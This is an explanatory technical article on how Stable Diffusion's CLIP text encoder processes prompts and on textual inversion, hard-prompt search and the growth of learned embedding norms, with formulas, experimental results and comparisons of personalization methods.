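# Textual inversion and optimized prompts as probes of the parts of text-embedding space that no word occupies

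## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and what a non-word input is

Textual inversion and hard-prompt search are two methods for finding inputs to a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. Both start from one or more example images and adjust the model's input in small steps until it fits them. Textual inversion produces a list of numbers (a vector) that belongs to no word, while hard-prompt search produces a string of real words and word fragments that often reads as nonsense. Either can make the model draw a particular toy or a painter's style without naming it. Most users want to put their own cat or teapot into new pictures, but researchers also use these inputs as probes. The model takes in text as points in a numerical space, and words occupy only scattered points in it. An input found by optimization gives some evidence of how the model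 behaves elsewhere in that space.

How much evidence an input provides depends on where it enters the model. An input's path is easy to trace in Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with publicly released weights, because anyone can stop the program at each stage and print the numbers.

### From typed text to picture

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives a prompt such as "a photo of a cat", a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Each token is a word, word fragment or symbol that the next component treats as one unit, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary, the list of possible tokens. Scrapbox's *CLIP*, a page of a personal wiki, lists the numbers for "a painting of a cat": 320 for "a", 3086 for "painting", 539 for "of", 320 again, and 2368 for "cat". Only the second number is different for "a photo of a cat". The tokenizer also adds a start token (49406) and an end token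 (49407), which makes seven tokens, and then pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77 with seventy more copies of the end token.

Each token number serves only to identify a row in a table. That row is the token embedding, the vector that represents the token from here on. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder called CLIP ViT-L/14, whose table has 49,408 rows of 768 numbers each. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a walk-through of the code, and Suzuki and Wang's *AI Applications Lecture 16* give the same size. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the encoder, gives the vocabulary size as 49,152 in the running text but 49,408 in its list of training settings. The larger figure matches the released model.

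Lookup alone would lose the order of the words, since both occurrences of "a" fetch the same row. The program therefore adds a position vector to each token embedding. These vectors come from a second, much smaller table, which holds one vector of 768 numbers for each of the 77 positions.

The 77 sums then pass through the text encoder's twelve-layer transformer. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and earlier positions only. The result is again 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. This encoder output is the only form in which the prompt reaches the part of the model that makes images.

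That part is the denoiser, a network that estimates how much of a noisy picture is noise. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group that released the model, the encoder output enters the denoiser through cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define the operation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

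where the queries Q come from the unfinished image, the keys K and values V come from the encoder output, and d is the length of a query or key vector. For each place in the image, the product QKᵀ gives a match score with each of the 77 text vectors. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the place receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. A patch where ears are forming can in this way take most of its guidance from the vector at "cat", while a patch of background takes it from elsewhere.

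The denoiser works on a compressed form of the image called a latent. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original. In Calvin University's worked example, generation begins with a latent of pure noise and runs for thirty steps. At each step the denoiser estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program multiplies the difference between the two estimates by 7.5, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, and removes some of the noise. The decoder half of the autoencoder then turns the finished latent into a picture.

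*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP text encoder as one of the two or three text encoders in the later generators SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX. In those models, a vector placed in CLIP's embedding table controls only part of the text signal, because the other encoders have their own tables.

### What training asks of the encoder and the denoiser

CLIP came first and had nothing to do with making pictures. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. The aim was that an image and its own caption should end up as similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

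cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In each training step, Radford and colleagues took a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and computed the cosine of every image with every caption. Training raised the cosine for the 32,768 true pairs and lowered it for the billion or so false ones. Researchers have since adopted this cosine, called CLIP similarity, as a general score of how much content an image shares with a text or another image.

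This objective scores whole captions. It does not require the rows of the token table to be arranged in any orderly way, or a point halfway between "cat" and "dog" to mean anything. During training, the encoder received only sums of a table row and a position vector. Its response to any other vector is a by-product of the weights it learned from those sums.

The denoiser has a different objective. Take a training image with its caption, compress the image to a latent, pick a noise level at random, and add that much random noise. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoder output for the caption, and produces an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise samples and noise levels:

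L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε is the noise, zₜ is the latent with noise of level t added, c is the encoder output, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser jointly under this loss. Stable Diffusion instead keeps CLIP's pretrained text encoder fixed, so training changes only the denoiser.

A caption lowers the loss to the extent that it helps the model separate picture from noise, and how much it helps depends on the noise level. In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) took an image generated from "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney" and computed its loss under that prompt and under the unrelated "Two dogs playing". The two losses were nearly the same up to roughly noise level 400 and differed only at higher levels, where so little of the picture remained that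 the text provided useful information.

With the image and all the weights held constant, the loss also measures how well an input fits the image, and an optimizer can lower it by changing the input. Textual inversion does this with a single token embedding.

### Three kinds of vector with 768 numbers

CLIP ViT-L/14 involves at least three embedding spaces, though writers often refer to "the embedding space" as if there were only one. The vectors in all three happen to have 768 entries, so a vector's shape doesn't show which space it belongs to.

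| Vector | How many | Where it comes from | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One per vocabulary entry, 49,408 in all | Lookup in the table | The text encoder, after addition of a position vector |
| Encoder output | 77 per prompt | The last layer of the text encoder | The denoiser, through cross-attention |
| CLIP text vector | One per prompt | The encoder output at the end token, multiplied by a further learned matrix | Comparison with images by cosine |

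*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) expresses the difference between the last two rows in formulas. CLIP condenses the caption to one vector to compare it with an image, while Stable Diffusion uses the full sequence. A prompt can therefore score well on CLIP similarity even if its full sequence works badly in the denoiser.

Textual inversion operates in token embedding space, the continuous space that contains the table's rows. This space is different from the space of encoder outputs. In "a photo of a cat", both occurrences of "a" have the same token embedding, but their encoder outputs differ because the second has a different position vector and is also influenced by the preceding "a photo of". The start token's output is the same for every prompt because no tokens precede it.

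The text encoder moves meaning towards the end of the sequence. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion generates similar images when all the end-token outputs are replaced with just one of them, which suggests that a single such vector already holds much of the prompt's meaning. The end token's row in the token table, by contrast, has no connection to any particular subject. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that the encoder outputs of version 1.4 fall into three clusters: the start token, the words of the prompt, and the end token together with its padding copies. Version 2.1 has a different encoder, whose tokenizer pads with the exclamation mark, and its padding outputs form their own cluster. So the output vectors group by their role in the sequence, and the choice of padding symbol changes the grouping. Distances between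 encoder outputs are therefore weak evidence about distances between words in the token table.

Popular image-generation interfaces let users put a word in parentheses to give it more weight. As Suzuki and Wang define it, this multiplies the text encoder's output at that word by 1.1 and leaves the token embedding unchanged. The multiplied vector may well be one that the encoder would not produce from any typed prompt, but the change is made in the encoder's output space, after the words have been converted to token embeddings and encoded.

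### Four kinds of input

An invented spelling cannot fall outside the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *CLIP*, the documentation for the most widely used code library, describes the tokenizer as byte-level, so it can break any string down to single bytes if larger pieces fail. In Scrapbox, the made-up word "bozuman" is split into three existing tokens, numbers 647, 4091 and 786, so the encoder receives three existing vectors in a new order. The much-discussed claim that gibberish words had stable meanings for OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 was about inputs of this sort.

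Nonsense sequences of existing tokens take the same route, but an optimizer usually picks the tokens directly, so nobody has to invent a spelling. A prompt made only of existing tokens is called a hard prompt, whether or not a person can read it. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) searched for hard prompts that fit a given image and found mixtures of real words and gibberish. For one picture, the prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire", its two main subjects. With 75 free positions and about 49,400 possible tokens for each, there are about 10³⁵² full-length hard prompts, and people have written only a tiny fraction of them.

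Free vectors are the remaining kind of non-word input, and the only kind not taken from the vocabulary's token embeddings. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) put a placeholder string in the prompt and replaced its token embedding with a vector they had optimized. Such a placeholder is called a pseudo-word. The more general term for one or more freely optimized input vectors is a soft prompt. As with any other prompt, the program then adds the position vector, the transformer mixes the result with its neighbours, and the denoiser receives 77 vectors. Users can't type a free vector, so they can't use one with a service that accepts only text.

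The table's rows are 49,408 isolated points in a continuous 768-dimensional space, so a vector chosen by almost any method will miss all of them. It will land in what can be called a non-lexical region, a part of token embedding space that contains no vocabulary vector. This alone is little evidence that the encoder's output will be unusual. Because the encoder is a continuous function, a vector very close to the row for "cat" produces almost exactly the same output as "cat" itself. Conversely, ordinary tokens in an order that no caption ever had may produce an output far from that of any normal sentence. How unusual an input is at the table and how unusual the encoder's output is when it reaches the denoiser therefore need separate measurements.

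If a free vector repeatedly makes the model draw a stranger's ceramic cat, the model may already have represented this cat and lacked only a word for it, since the search changed none of the model's weights. The vector may also have supplied the missing information. Its 768 adjustable numbers have room for details that the optimizer took from the photographs, and a model that can draw ears, glaze and painted whiskers separately may need only instructions for combining them. Either explanation would lead us to expect a good picture of the cat, so the picture cannot show whether the model already represented the cat or the search added that information.

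## Learning a pseudo-word from a few images

Researchers first learned vectors of this kind for image search, a task that involves no drawing. Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, wanted to find photographs of one particular skirt or toy wagon from a written query that also described the scene. They left CLIP's weights alone and gave the object a pseudo-word. In their method, PALAVRA, a small network takes a few photographs and outputs a first guess at the pseudo-word's token embedding. Gradient steps then refine the guess by lowering a loss that simplifies to

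log(1 + 2 · exp(cos(η, ẑ) − cos(z̄, ẑ)))

Here ẑ is CLIP's text vector for "A photo of a" followed by the pseudo-word, z̄ is the average of CLIP's vectors for the photographs, and η is CLIP's text vector for the object's general type, such as "skirt". The loss falls as ẑ moves towards the average for the photographs and away from the vector for the general type. Cohen and colleagues scored retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the right image in the results. On fashion photographs, PALAVRA reached 28.4%, compared with 18.8% for the best alternative, which averaged CLIP's text and image vectors.

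The guessing network worked well only with an extra training term that pulled its outputs towards the embeddings of real words. Removing that term lowered the score before any refinement from 22.1% to 16.1%. Cohen and colleagues suspect that without it the network learned to place its vectors in sparse regions of the input space, where a vector can achieve a low training loss and still generalize badly.

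Gal and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Cohen's, tried PALAVRA's pseudo-words in CLIP-guided image generators. The pictures usually contained the beach or the moon from the prompt, but the object came out wrong and the images looked corrupted. A pseudo-word may only need to record that a mug is black and white with text-like marks to distinguish it from other mugs. Drawing the mug requires much more detail, so they switched to a loss that depends on the picture itself.

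### The algorithm

They worked with a latent diffusion model of 1.4 billion parameters, a predecessor of Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder is a BERT-style transformer, which Rombach and colleagues had trained together with the denoiser. Textual inversion on this model runs as follows:

1. Collect three to five photographs of the object, with different backgrounds or poses.
2. Choose a placeholder string and give it a token embedding of its own. Start from a copy of the embedding of a coarse one-word description, such as "cat" or "sculpture".
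3. Pick one of the photographs, compress it to a latent, and add random noise at a randomly chosen level.
4. Pick a neutral caption template, such as "a photo of a …", "a rendition of the …" or "a dark photo of the …", and put the placeholder in the gap.
5. Run the text encoder and the denoiser, and compare the estimated noise with the noise that went in.
6. Compute how the error would change with each number in the placeholder's embedding, and move those numbers a small step in the direction that lowers it. Change nothing else.
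7. Go back to step 3, for 5,000 steps in all.

The objective is the denoiser's own training loss with a different unknown:

v* = arg min over v of E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(y, v))‖² ]

Here y is the caption template and v is the embedding in the placeholder's position. The loss is averaged over the few photographs, the templates, the noise samples and the noise levels, and the same v is used for all of them. Encoding a detail that appears in only one photograph lowers the average loss less than encoding a detail common to all, so training favours the object over its surroundings as long as the surroundings differ.

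Gal and colleagues used a batch size of 4 on two V100 graphics processors. They multiplied the base learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by the batch size and the number of processors, raising it from 0.005 to 0.04. Learning one concept took about two hours. Most of that time was spent tracing the error back through the denoiser and the text encoder, since the embedding is at the start of the computation.

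Gal and colleagues varied the number of photographs of one headless sculpture from 1 to 25 and got the best results with about five. Larger sets moved the embedding farther from real words, which hurt editing and hardly improved the likeness. The original experiments also owed part of their success to small sets of clean, well-chosen photographs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, ran the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with unsorted web images of things such as axolotls and emperor penguin chicks. With 200 random images, the pseudo-word picked up colour and texture but not the right shape. With 1,000, the shape improved but the details were still missing.

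### Measuring likeness and editability

Gal and colleagues scored pseudo-words on both likeness and editability, because a pseudo-word that only reproduces the original photographs is of little use. They measured likeness by generating 64 images per concept from "A photo of" plus the pseudo-word, then averaging the CLIP similarity between these images and the photographs. Editability is how well a pseudo-word lets the rest of a prompt take effect. To measure it, they wrote prompts that changed the background ("on the moon"), the style ("an oil painting of") or the composition ("Elmo holding a"). They generated 64 images per prompt, averaged the images' CLIP vectors, and computed the cosine similarity between that average and CLIP's vector for the prompt without the pseudo-word.

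The likeness and editability scores are not very informative on their own. A program that returned the training photographs for every prompt would score very well on likeness. One that ignored the pseudo-word, and drew an empty moonscape when asked for the object on the moon, would score very well on editability. Gal and colleagues included both as reference points.

The learned pseudo-words scored about as high on likeness as photographs drawn at random from the training set. CLIP similarity mostly reflects what kind of thing an image shows and is much less sensitive to exact shape, as Gal and colleagues point out, so a high score doesn't mean the copy is perfect. For most of the example pictures in the paper, they generated 16 candidates and chose the best by hand, although they also published uncurated galleries.

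Rankings from a user study largely agreed with the CLIP scores. The study used two questionnaires, each with 600 responses. In one, people ranked the outputs of five models by similarity to four photographs of the concept. In the other, they ranked the outputs by how well each fitted a text such as "A photo on the beach".

### Why written descriptions did worse

The same tests included human captions. Gal and colleagues showed paid annotators four images of each concept and asked for a description that would let an artist recreate it. For each concept, they collected five short captions of at most 12 words and five long ones of at most 30, and put them in the prompt where the pseudo-word would go. The captions did worse than the pseudo-word on both likeness and editability.

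The likeness is poorer because people describe the most prominent features, and a sentence is too short to specify the exact colour pattern on a teapot. One of the test objects, a mug shaped like a skull, is hard to describe at all.

The poorer editing is more surprising, since captions consist of ordinary words, which the model was trained on. Gal and colleagues suggest that vision-and-language models tend to respond to only some of the meaningful words in a prompt. If thirty words describe the teapot and three describe the beach, the model may leave out the beach. A pseudo-word occupies only one position, so the prompt stays short.

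This comparison is somewhat unfair to language. The annotators wrote for an imagined artist and never saw the images the model generated from their descriptions, while the optimizer had 5,000 rounds of feedback from the model. The result shows that descriptions written without feedback are worse than an optimized vector. A better string of existing tokens may exist, but finding it requires a search.

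### Likeness against editability

Gal and colleagues also tried several modifications of the method, most of which had worked for the older problem of finding the input that makes a generative adversarial network (an earlier type of image generator) reproduce a given picture. The variants fell roughly along a curve when plotted by the two scores. Embeddings far from those of real words captured more of the object's details than embeddings close to them, but they responded poorly to the rest of the prompt, which made them harder to edit.

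Changing the learning rate alone moved a pseudo-word along this curve. The search starts at a real word and, given the same photographs, can end near it with a base rate of 0.0001 or much farther away with 0.02. A learned embedding's position therefore depends on the optimizer's settings as well as the concept, so its distance from the vocabulary is hard to interpret without knowing those settings.

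Penalizing the distance between the embedding and the coarse word had a similar effect to a low learning rate, improving editing but reducing detail. Vectors near "cat" evidently still work as nouns in a sentence, but none that the penalty allowed matched the particular cat well enough.

Using two or three vectors per concept instead of one gave about the same likeness and made editing considerably worse. Introducing them gradually, with the second vector after 2,000 steps and the third after 4,000, did not solve the problem. The size of a single vector apparently did not limit the likeness on this model, as measured by CLIP.

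Another variant gave each photograph a private pseudo-word in addition to the shared one, in templates of the form "A photo of [shared] with [private]". This was meant to put backgrounds into the private vectors and keep them out of the shared one, but it did not improve on the plain method. The loss scores only the complete prompt, so it does not force the two vectors to divide the information as the template's wording suggests.

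Gal and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator after learning a pseudo-word. This improved shapes, but the images had visible artifacts, and at high guidance (the multiplier that exaggerates the prompt's effect) the model no longer followed even simple prompts. They also tried starting generation from noise computed from one of the photographs instead of random noise, but this preserved the object's outline only when guidance was too low for the prompt to take effect.

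### What causes the trade-off

*Decoupled Guidance* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account of the trade-off, which distance from real words describes but does not explain. Using 39 subjects with 25 prompts each, it compares the cross-attention weights inside Stable Diffusion 2.1 when a prompt contains an ordinary noun such as "dog" and when a learned pseudo-word replaces that noun. Attention was spread fairly evenly over the words in prompts with the noun, but a median of 86% went to the pseudo-word when it was used instead, and words such as "purple", "rug" and "forest" received almost none.

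Softmax makes the attention weights at each place in the image add up to one, so any weight on the pseudo-word leaves less for the other words. This doesn't raise the loss during training, because the neutral templates mention nothing else that the model needs to draw. The problem appears only later, when a user adds something to the prompt, such as a purple rug. This competition for weight also weakens the 2022 explanation of why pseudo-words work better than captions for editing, because a pseudo-word can take weight from the rest of the scene even though it occupies only one position.

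Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with several vectors per subject. They measured likeness with DINO, a vision network trained on images without captions, and editability with the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. The last row of the table is from their main comparison, in which they trained a single vector for longer.

| Learned vectors | Training steps | Likeness (DINO) | Editability (CLIP) |
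|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.539 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.639 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.664 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.266 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 0.273 |

They conclude that limited capacity is not the main cause of the trade-off, because extra vectors made editing worse. In one example prompt, the subject's share of attention rose from 89.1% with one vector to 96.0% with five. But the extra vectors did improve likeness by a quarter, a gain Gal and colleagues had not seen when they measured likeness with CLIP. The last row suggests that part of this gain comes from faster training. If the other settings were comparable, one vector with three times the training reaches nearly the same point as two vectors with 1,000 steps. More vectors and more steps both seem to move the solution along the same trade-off curve.

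The best evidence for the attention account is what happens when the pseudo-word and the scene no longer share a prompt. Kim and colleagues run the denoiser once with only the pseudo-word, once with an ordinary prompt such as "a dog in the snow", and once with no prompt, and combine the three noise estimates:

ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + 7.5 · (ε̂(scene) − ε̂(∅)) + 3.0 · (ε̂(subject) − ε̂(∅))

where ∅ stands for the empty prompt. With the same learned vectors, this change alone raised the editability score from 0.275 to 0.300, and likeness to the subject rose slightly too. Some of the gain in editability is unsurprising, because one of the prompts now contains only ordinary words. Still, the vectors themselves had not moved any closer to the vocabulary. A vector in a non-lexical region can thus coexist with a detailed scene, as long as it does not have to share softmax weights with the words that describe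 it. Kim and colleagues did not establish which property of the vector attracts so much attention, though its length is an obvious candidate.

### Searching without gradients

Textual inversion as Gal and colleagues designed it needs access to the model's internals, because the gradient has to travel back through every layer. Fei, Fan and Huang (2023), in *Gradient-Free Textual Inversion*, found pseudo-words for Stable Diffusion by running the model forwards only. They write the embedding as

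e = e₀ + Wq

where e₀ is a fixed starting vector, q is a list of 256 adjustable numbers, and W is a fixed matrix that converts q into a shift in token embedding space. An evolution strategy does the searching. It draws 30 candidates for q from a normal distribution, computes the denoising loss of each, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest loss. All candidates in a round face the same noise level, since otherwise a lucky draw of an easy level could decide the contest. Fei and colleagues ran 8,000 to 13,000 such steps.

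The starting vector is a weighted sum of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary. Each token's weight grows with the exponential of the CLIP similarity between the photographs and a prompt containing that token. As the formula is written, the weights are nearly uniform. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another, and with some 49,000 tokens in the sum, the result must be fairly close to a plain average of the embeddings. Even so, 5,000 steps from this start gave results comparable to 10,000 steps from a random token embedding.

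Using the 256 directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings vary most for W worked about as well as using random directions scaled to match the vocabulary's spread. Eight evaluators then judged whether generated images matched the concept, with 20 images for each of 50 concepts. They accepted 88.2% of the images from the restricted search, 81.3% from standard textual inversion, and 57.6% from an evolution strategy in the full space. With only eight evaluators, the lead over standard textual inversion is weak evidence that the restricted search is better. The large gap between the restricted and full-space searches shows how much harder it is to search without gradients when all directions are open.

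Because 256 dimensions were enough, good pseudo-words do not require an exact setting of every coordinate. Usable ones exist in a fairly small subspace of token embedding space, even when that subspace follows the vocabulary's main directions. Fei and colleagues also saw the usual trade-off between likeness and editability within the subspace. As they raised the number of dimensions from 64 to 512, likeness rose slowly, while editability rose at first and then fell. Using two or three pseudo-words again brought no clear gain in likeness and made editing worse.

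### What one vector captured and what it missed

The 2022 pseudo-words captured more than surface appearance. A bowl learned this way could hold food in new pictures, although the training captions did not mention this use. A Furby toy kept its bird-like head while its colours changed to suit an album cover. Presumably some of this comes from the starting word, because an embedding that starts at "bowl" and moves a limited distance may keep much of what the model associates with bowls.

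Textual inversion also worked for styles. Gal and colleagues replaced the photographs with several works by one artist and the templates with "A painting in the style of …". The images now shared a style of painting, and the learned vector transferred that style to other subjects.

They also learned a replacement for a word the model already had. Prompts with "doctor" gave pictures with little variety in gender and ethnicity. A new embedding, trained on a small, deliberately diverse set of images, gave a visibly wider range of people. The evidence is sample images without a count, so the size of the effect is unknown. This case differs from the skull mug because the model could surely already draw many kinds of doctors, and the ordinary word just led to a narrow selection of them. We can't assume that the model could already draw anything comparable to the mug.

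The main failure was that the pictures often captured the object's character but not its exact shape. Gal and colleagues consider this often sufficient for artistic work, and hope that better control will later make the method usable for tasks that need more precision. The model could also draw one pseudo-word's object in another's style, but it could not reliably place two learned objects side by side. Gal and colleagues suspect this is because each training photograph shows a single concept at the centre. But the generator may handle spatial relations poorly even with ordinary words, as Cohen and colleagues had already noted of CLIP.

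### What personalization uses now

Textual inversion is now mostly a baseline for generating pictures of a particular subject, such as one's own cat. Kim and colleagues asked 104 people to pick the best of six methods for 16 combinations of prompt and reference images. Participants chose textual inversion 1.9% of the time for likeness and 4.2% for following the prompt. They chose DreamBooth, which adjusts the generator's weights to the photographs, 8.7% and 7.2% of the time, and Kim and colleagues' own method 49.7% and 43.4%. That method also learns token embeddings for a frozen model, but it uses five per subject and a different set for each cross-attention layer. One reason to keep using learned embeddings is that they need little storage. A pseudo-word for Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes 4 kilobytes and Kim and colleagues' method takes 320, while DreamBooth takes 3.4 gigabytes per subject.

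*Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) replaces the long optimization with a small network that predicts a pseudo-word's embedding directly from CLIP features, much as PALAVRA did for its first guess. The paper reports that this takes 2 seconds per image, compared with 2,400 seconds for textual inversion. However, the method also fine-tunes the image generator, which makes it less useful for studying the original model.

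Other recent systems have no pseudo-word and take the reference images as part of the prompt. *UniCustom* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two descriptions of each image, one of its content and one of its fine visual detail, and feeds them with the text into a vision-language model, whose outputs guide the image generator. A user can write "the woman from Picture 1" and "the hat from Picture 2" without training the system on either subject. On OmniContext, a benchmark for such requests, UniCustom averaged 7.84, the highest of the open models tested, while the commercial models GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 9.24 and 8.92.

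Combining several subjects remains difficult for many of these systems. Xu and colleagues describe models that identify the right person in the instruction and then draw that person with features from another reference image. One open model, FLUX-Kontext, scored 7.09 with a single character and 2.49 with several. GPT-Image-2 dropped only from 9.24 to 9.13.

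## The length and direction of learned embeddings

Gal and colleagues tracked how far a learned embedding lies from real words, but an embedding can be far from "cat" either because it points in a different direction or because it points the same way and is much longer. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines direction and length separately. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the paper's experiments, mostly on the image generator SDXL, vocabulary vectors had a length of about 0.4, while standard textual inversion often produced vectors longer than 20. The directions also drifted; for example, a pseudo-word for one particular cat moved away from the directions of both "cat" and "kitten".

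Others have seen the same growth. Pang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, trained pseudo-words for faces on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and got vectors up to 100 times as long as the initial ones. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment*, tracked a pseudo-word for one actor's face, starting from "man". Its vector became much longer than those of "man", "woman" and "person" and approached the length of the start and end tokens. Those two tokens are in every prompt, so the encoder did process long vectors in training, but only at the start and end of a caption and never in the place of a noun.

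### Why the vectors grow

The way the optimizer scales its steps may explain much of the growth. Textual inversion normally uses AdamW, which divides the gradient for each entry by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In the first steps, each entry therefore moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient is. Kim, Park and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for standard textual inversion and multiplied it by the batch size of 4, which gives 0.02. If all 768 entries move by 0.02, the first step has a length of 0.02 · √768, or about 0.55, which is longer than a typical vocabulary vector. Training ran for 500 steps, and 40 steps of this size in a constant direction would be enough to produce a vector of length about 22.

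The loss does little to reverse this growth in length, because lengthening an already long vector hardly changes the encoder's output, as the next derivation shows. If length has no effect on the loss, the gradient is at right angles to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step in that direction always makes the vector longer. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the 2022 finding that a very low learning rate leaves the embedding near its starting word.

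### Neighbours by angle and by distance

If length carried meaning in the vocabulary, a pseudo-word's length of 20 might be meaningful too. To check, Kim, Park and colleagues listed the tokens nearest to "apple" by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and by Euclidean distance (the ordinary straight-line distance), which also depends on length.

| Rank | Nearest by cosine | Nearest by Euclidean distance |
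|---|---|---|
| 1 | apples | U+2069 (an invisible formatting character) |
| 2 | fruit | altrin |
| 3 | peach | lestwe |
| 4 | pear | heartnews |
| 5 | egg | samanthaprabhu |

The results for "study" were similar. Its neighbours included "studies", "studying" and "research" by cosine, but "texanscheer" and "instaweatherpro" by Euclidean distance. A few of the Euclidean neighbours of "writing" were related to writing, such as "poetryday" and "fakespeare", so Euclidean distance partly reflects meaning.

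The paper describes the Euclidean neighbours as unrelated tokens of similar length. The formula for the distance suggests a slightly different explanation:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity would rank tokens identically if all tokens had the same length. Because lengths differ, short vectors have an advantage under Euclidean distance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "apple" and a related word both have length 0.4 and a cosine of 0.4, which puts them 0.44 apart. An unrelated token of length 0.1, at right angles to "apple", is closer, at 0.41.

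The length of a learned embedding can make it hard to tell which word a pseudo-word is closest to. A vector of length 20 is between 19.6 and 20.4 away from every vocabulary vector of length 0.4, whatever either of them means, so Euclidean distance barely separates the candidates. Cosine similarity can at least distinguish them. Lengths far outside the usual range cause trouble, but moderate changes seem harmless. When Kim, Park and colleagues gave a token various fixed lengths, or used the length of "cat" for a learned cat instead of the vocabulary's average, the pictures stayed much the same.

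### Why a long vector interferes with the prompt

Write the input at the pseudo-word's position as

x = m · v + p

where v is a direction (a vector of length 1), m is the length of the embedding, and p is the position vector. Before each layer's computation, the text encoder normalizes x. In the simpler of the two common versions, this means

Norm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of entries. The other version, LayerNorm, which CLIP uses, subtracts the average entry first. In both versions, multiplying x by a positive number leaves the result unchanged. We can therefore divide the input by m:

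Norm(m · v + p) = Norm(v + p/m)

The position term is now scaled by 1/m. Suppose p has length 0.1 and is at right angles to v. Adding p turns the vector by about 14 degrees when m = 0.4 but by only 0.3 degrees when m = 20, so in the second case the layer receives nearly the same input wherever the pseudo-word appears in the sentence.

Length also limits what the layers can do. Each layer computes an update from the normalized vector and adds it to the vector as it was before normalization:

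x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

Normalized vectors all have about the same size, so the update F has some maximum length B, however long x is. Adding something of length B to a much longer vector can hardly turn it. The angle is at most arcsin(B/‖x‖), provided that B is smaller than ‖x‖. For a stack of layers whose maximum updates add up to S, Kim, Park and colleagues prove that

total turn ≤ (π/2) · S / (‖x₀‖ − S), if ‖x₀‖ > S

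where x₀ is the input to the first layer and the angle is in radians. Take twelve layers with a maximum update of 0.25 each, again as invented numbers, so that S = 3. An input of length 20 can turn by at most 0.28 radians, or 16 degrees. An input of length 40 can turn by at most about 7. For an input of length 0.4 the condition fails, and the bound says nothing. A short vector may turn a great deal or hardly at all.

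The encoder adds context to a word by turning its vector. In "a painting of a dog", the layers add information from "painting" to the vector at "dog". If a pseudo-word's vector cannot turn, it passes through the layers largely unchanged.

Kim, Park and colleagues give the example of "A painting of" a learned dog "wearing a santa hat", where the model may draw the dog and leave out the hat. The derivation explains only part of this failure. In CLIP's encoder, later words cannot affect the vectors at earlier positions, so the hat could not change the vector at "dog" even if the learned embedding had a normal length. Something else must weaken the hat's effect on the image, perhaps the pseudo-word's dominance of the denoiser's attention, which *Decoupled Guidance* measured in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The embedding's length cannot cause that dominance directly because, as Pang and colleagues note,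 that model's text encoder ends with a normalization that brings long and short vectors to a similar scale before the denoiser receives them. If the length of the input affects attention, it must do so by changing the direction of the encoder's output.

### Testing the two effects

Kim, Park and colleagues tested the loss of position by training a small classifier to predict a token's place in the prompt from the output of the encoder's first normalization. The classifier was right every time for ordinary tokens. When they multiplied single token embeddings by factors from 0.5 to 16, its accuracy fell quickly above the normal length. Its accuracy was close to zero on embeddings from standard textual inversion and perfect on embeddings from their own method, which fixes the length at a normal value.

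This doesn't quite show that the position information has vanished. The classifier was trained on vectors of normal length, and one trained on long vectors might find the faint trace that remains. But the encoder's layers were also trained on normal-length vectors, so they probably have similar trouble detecting it.

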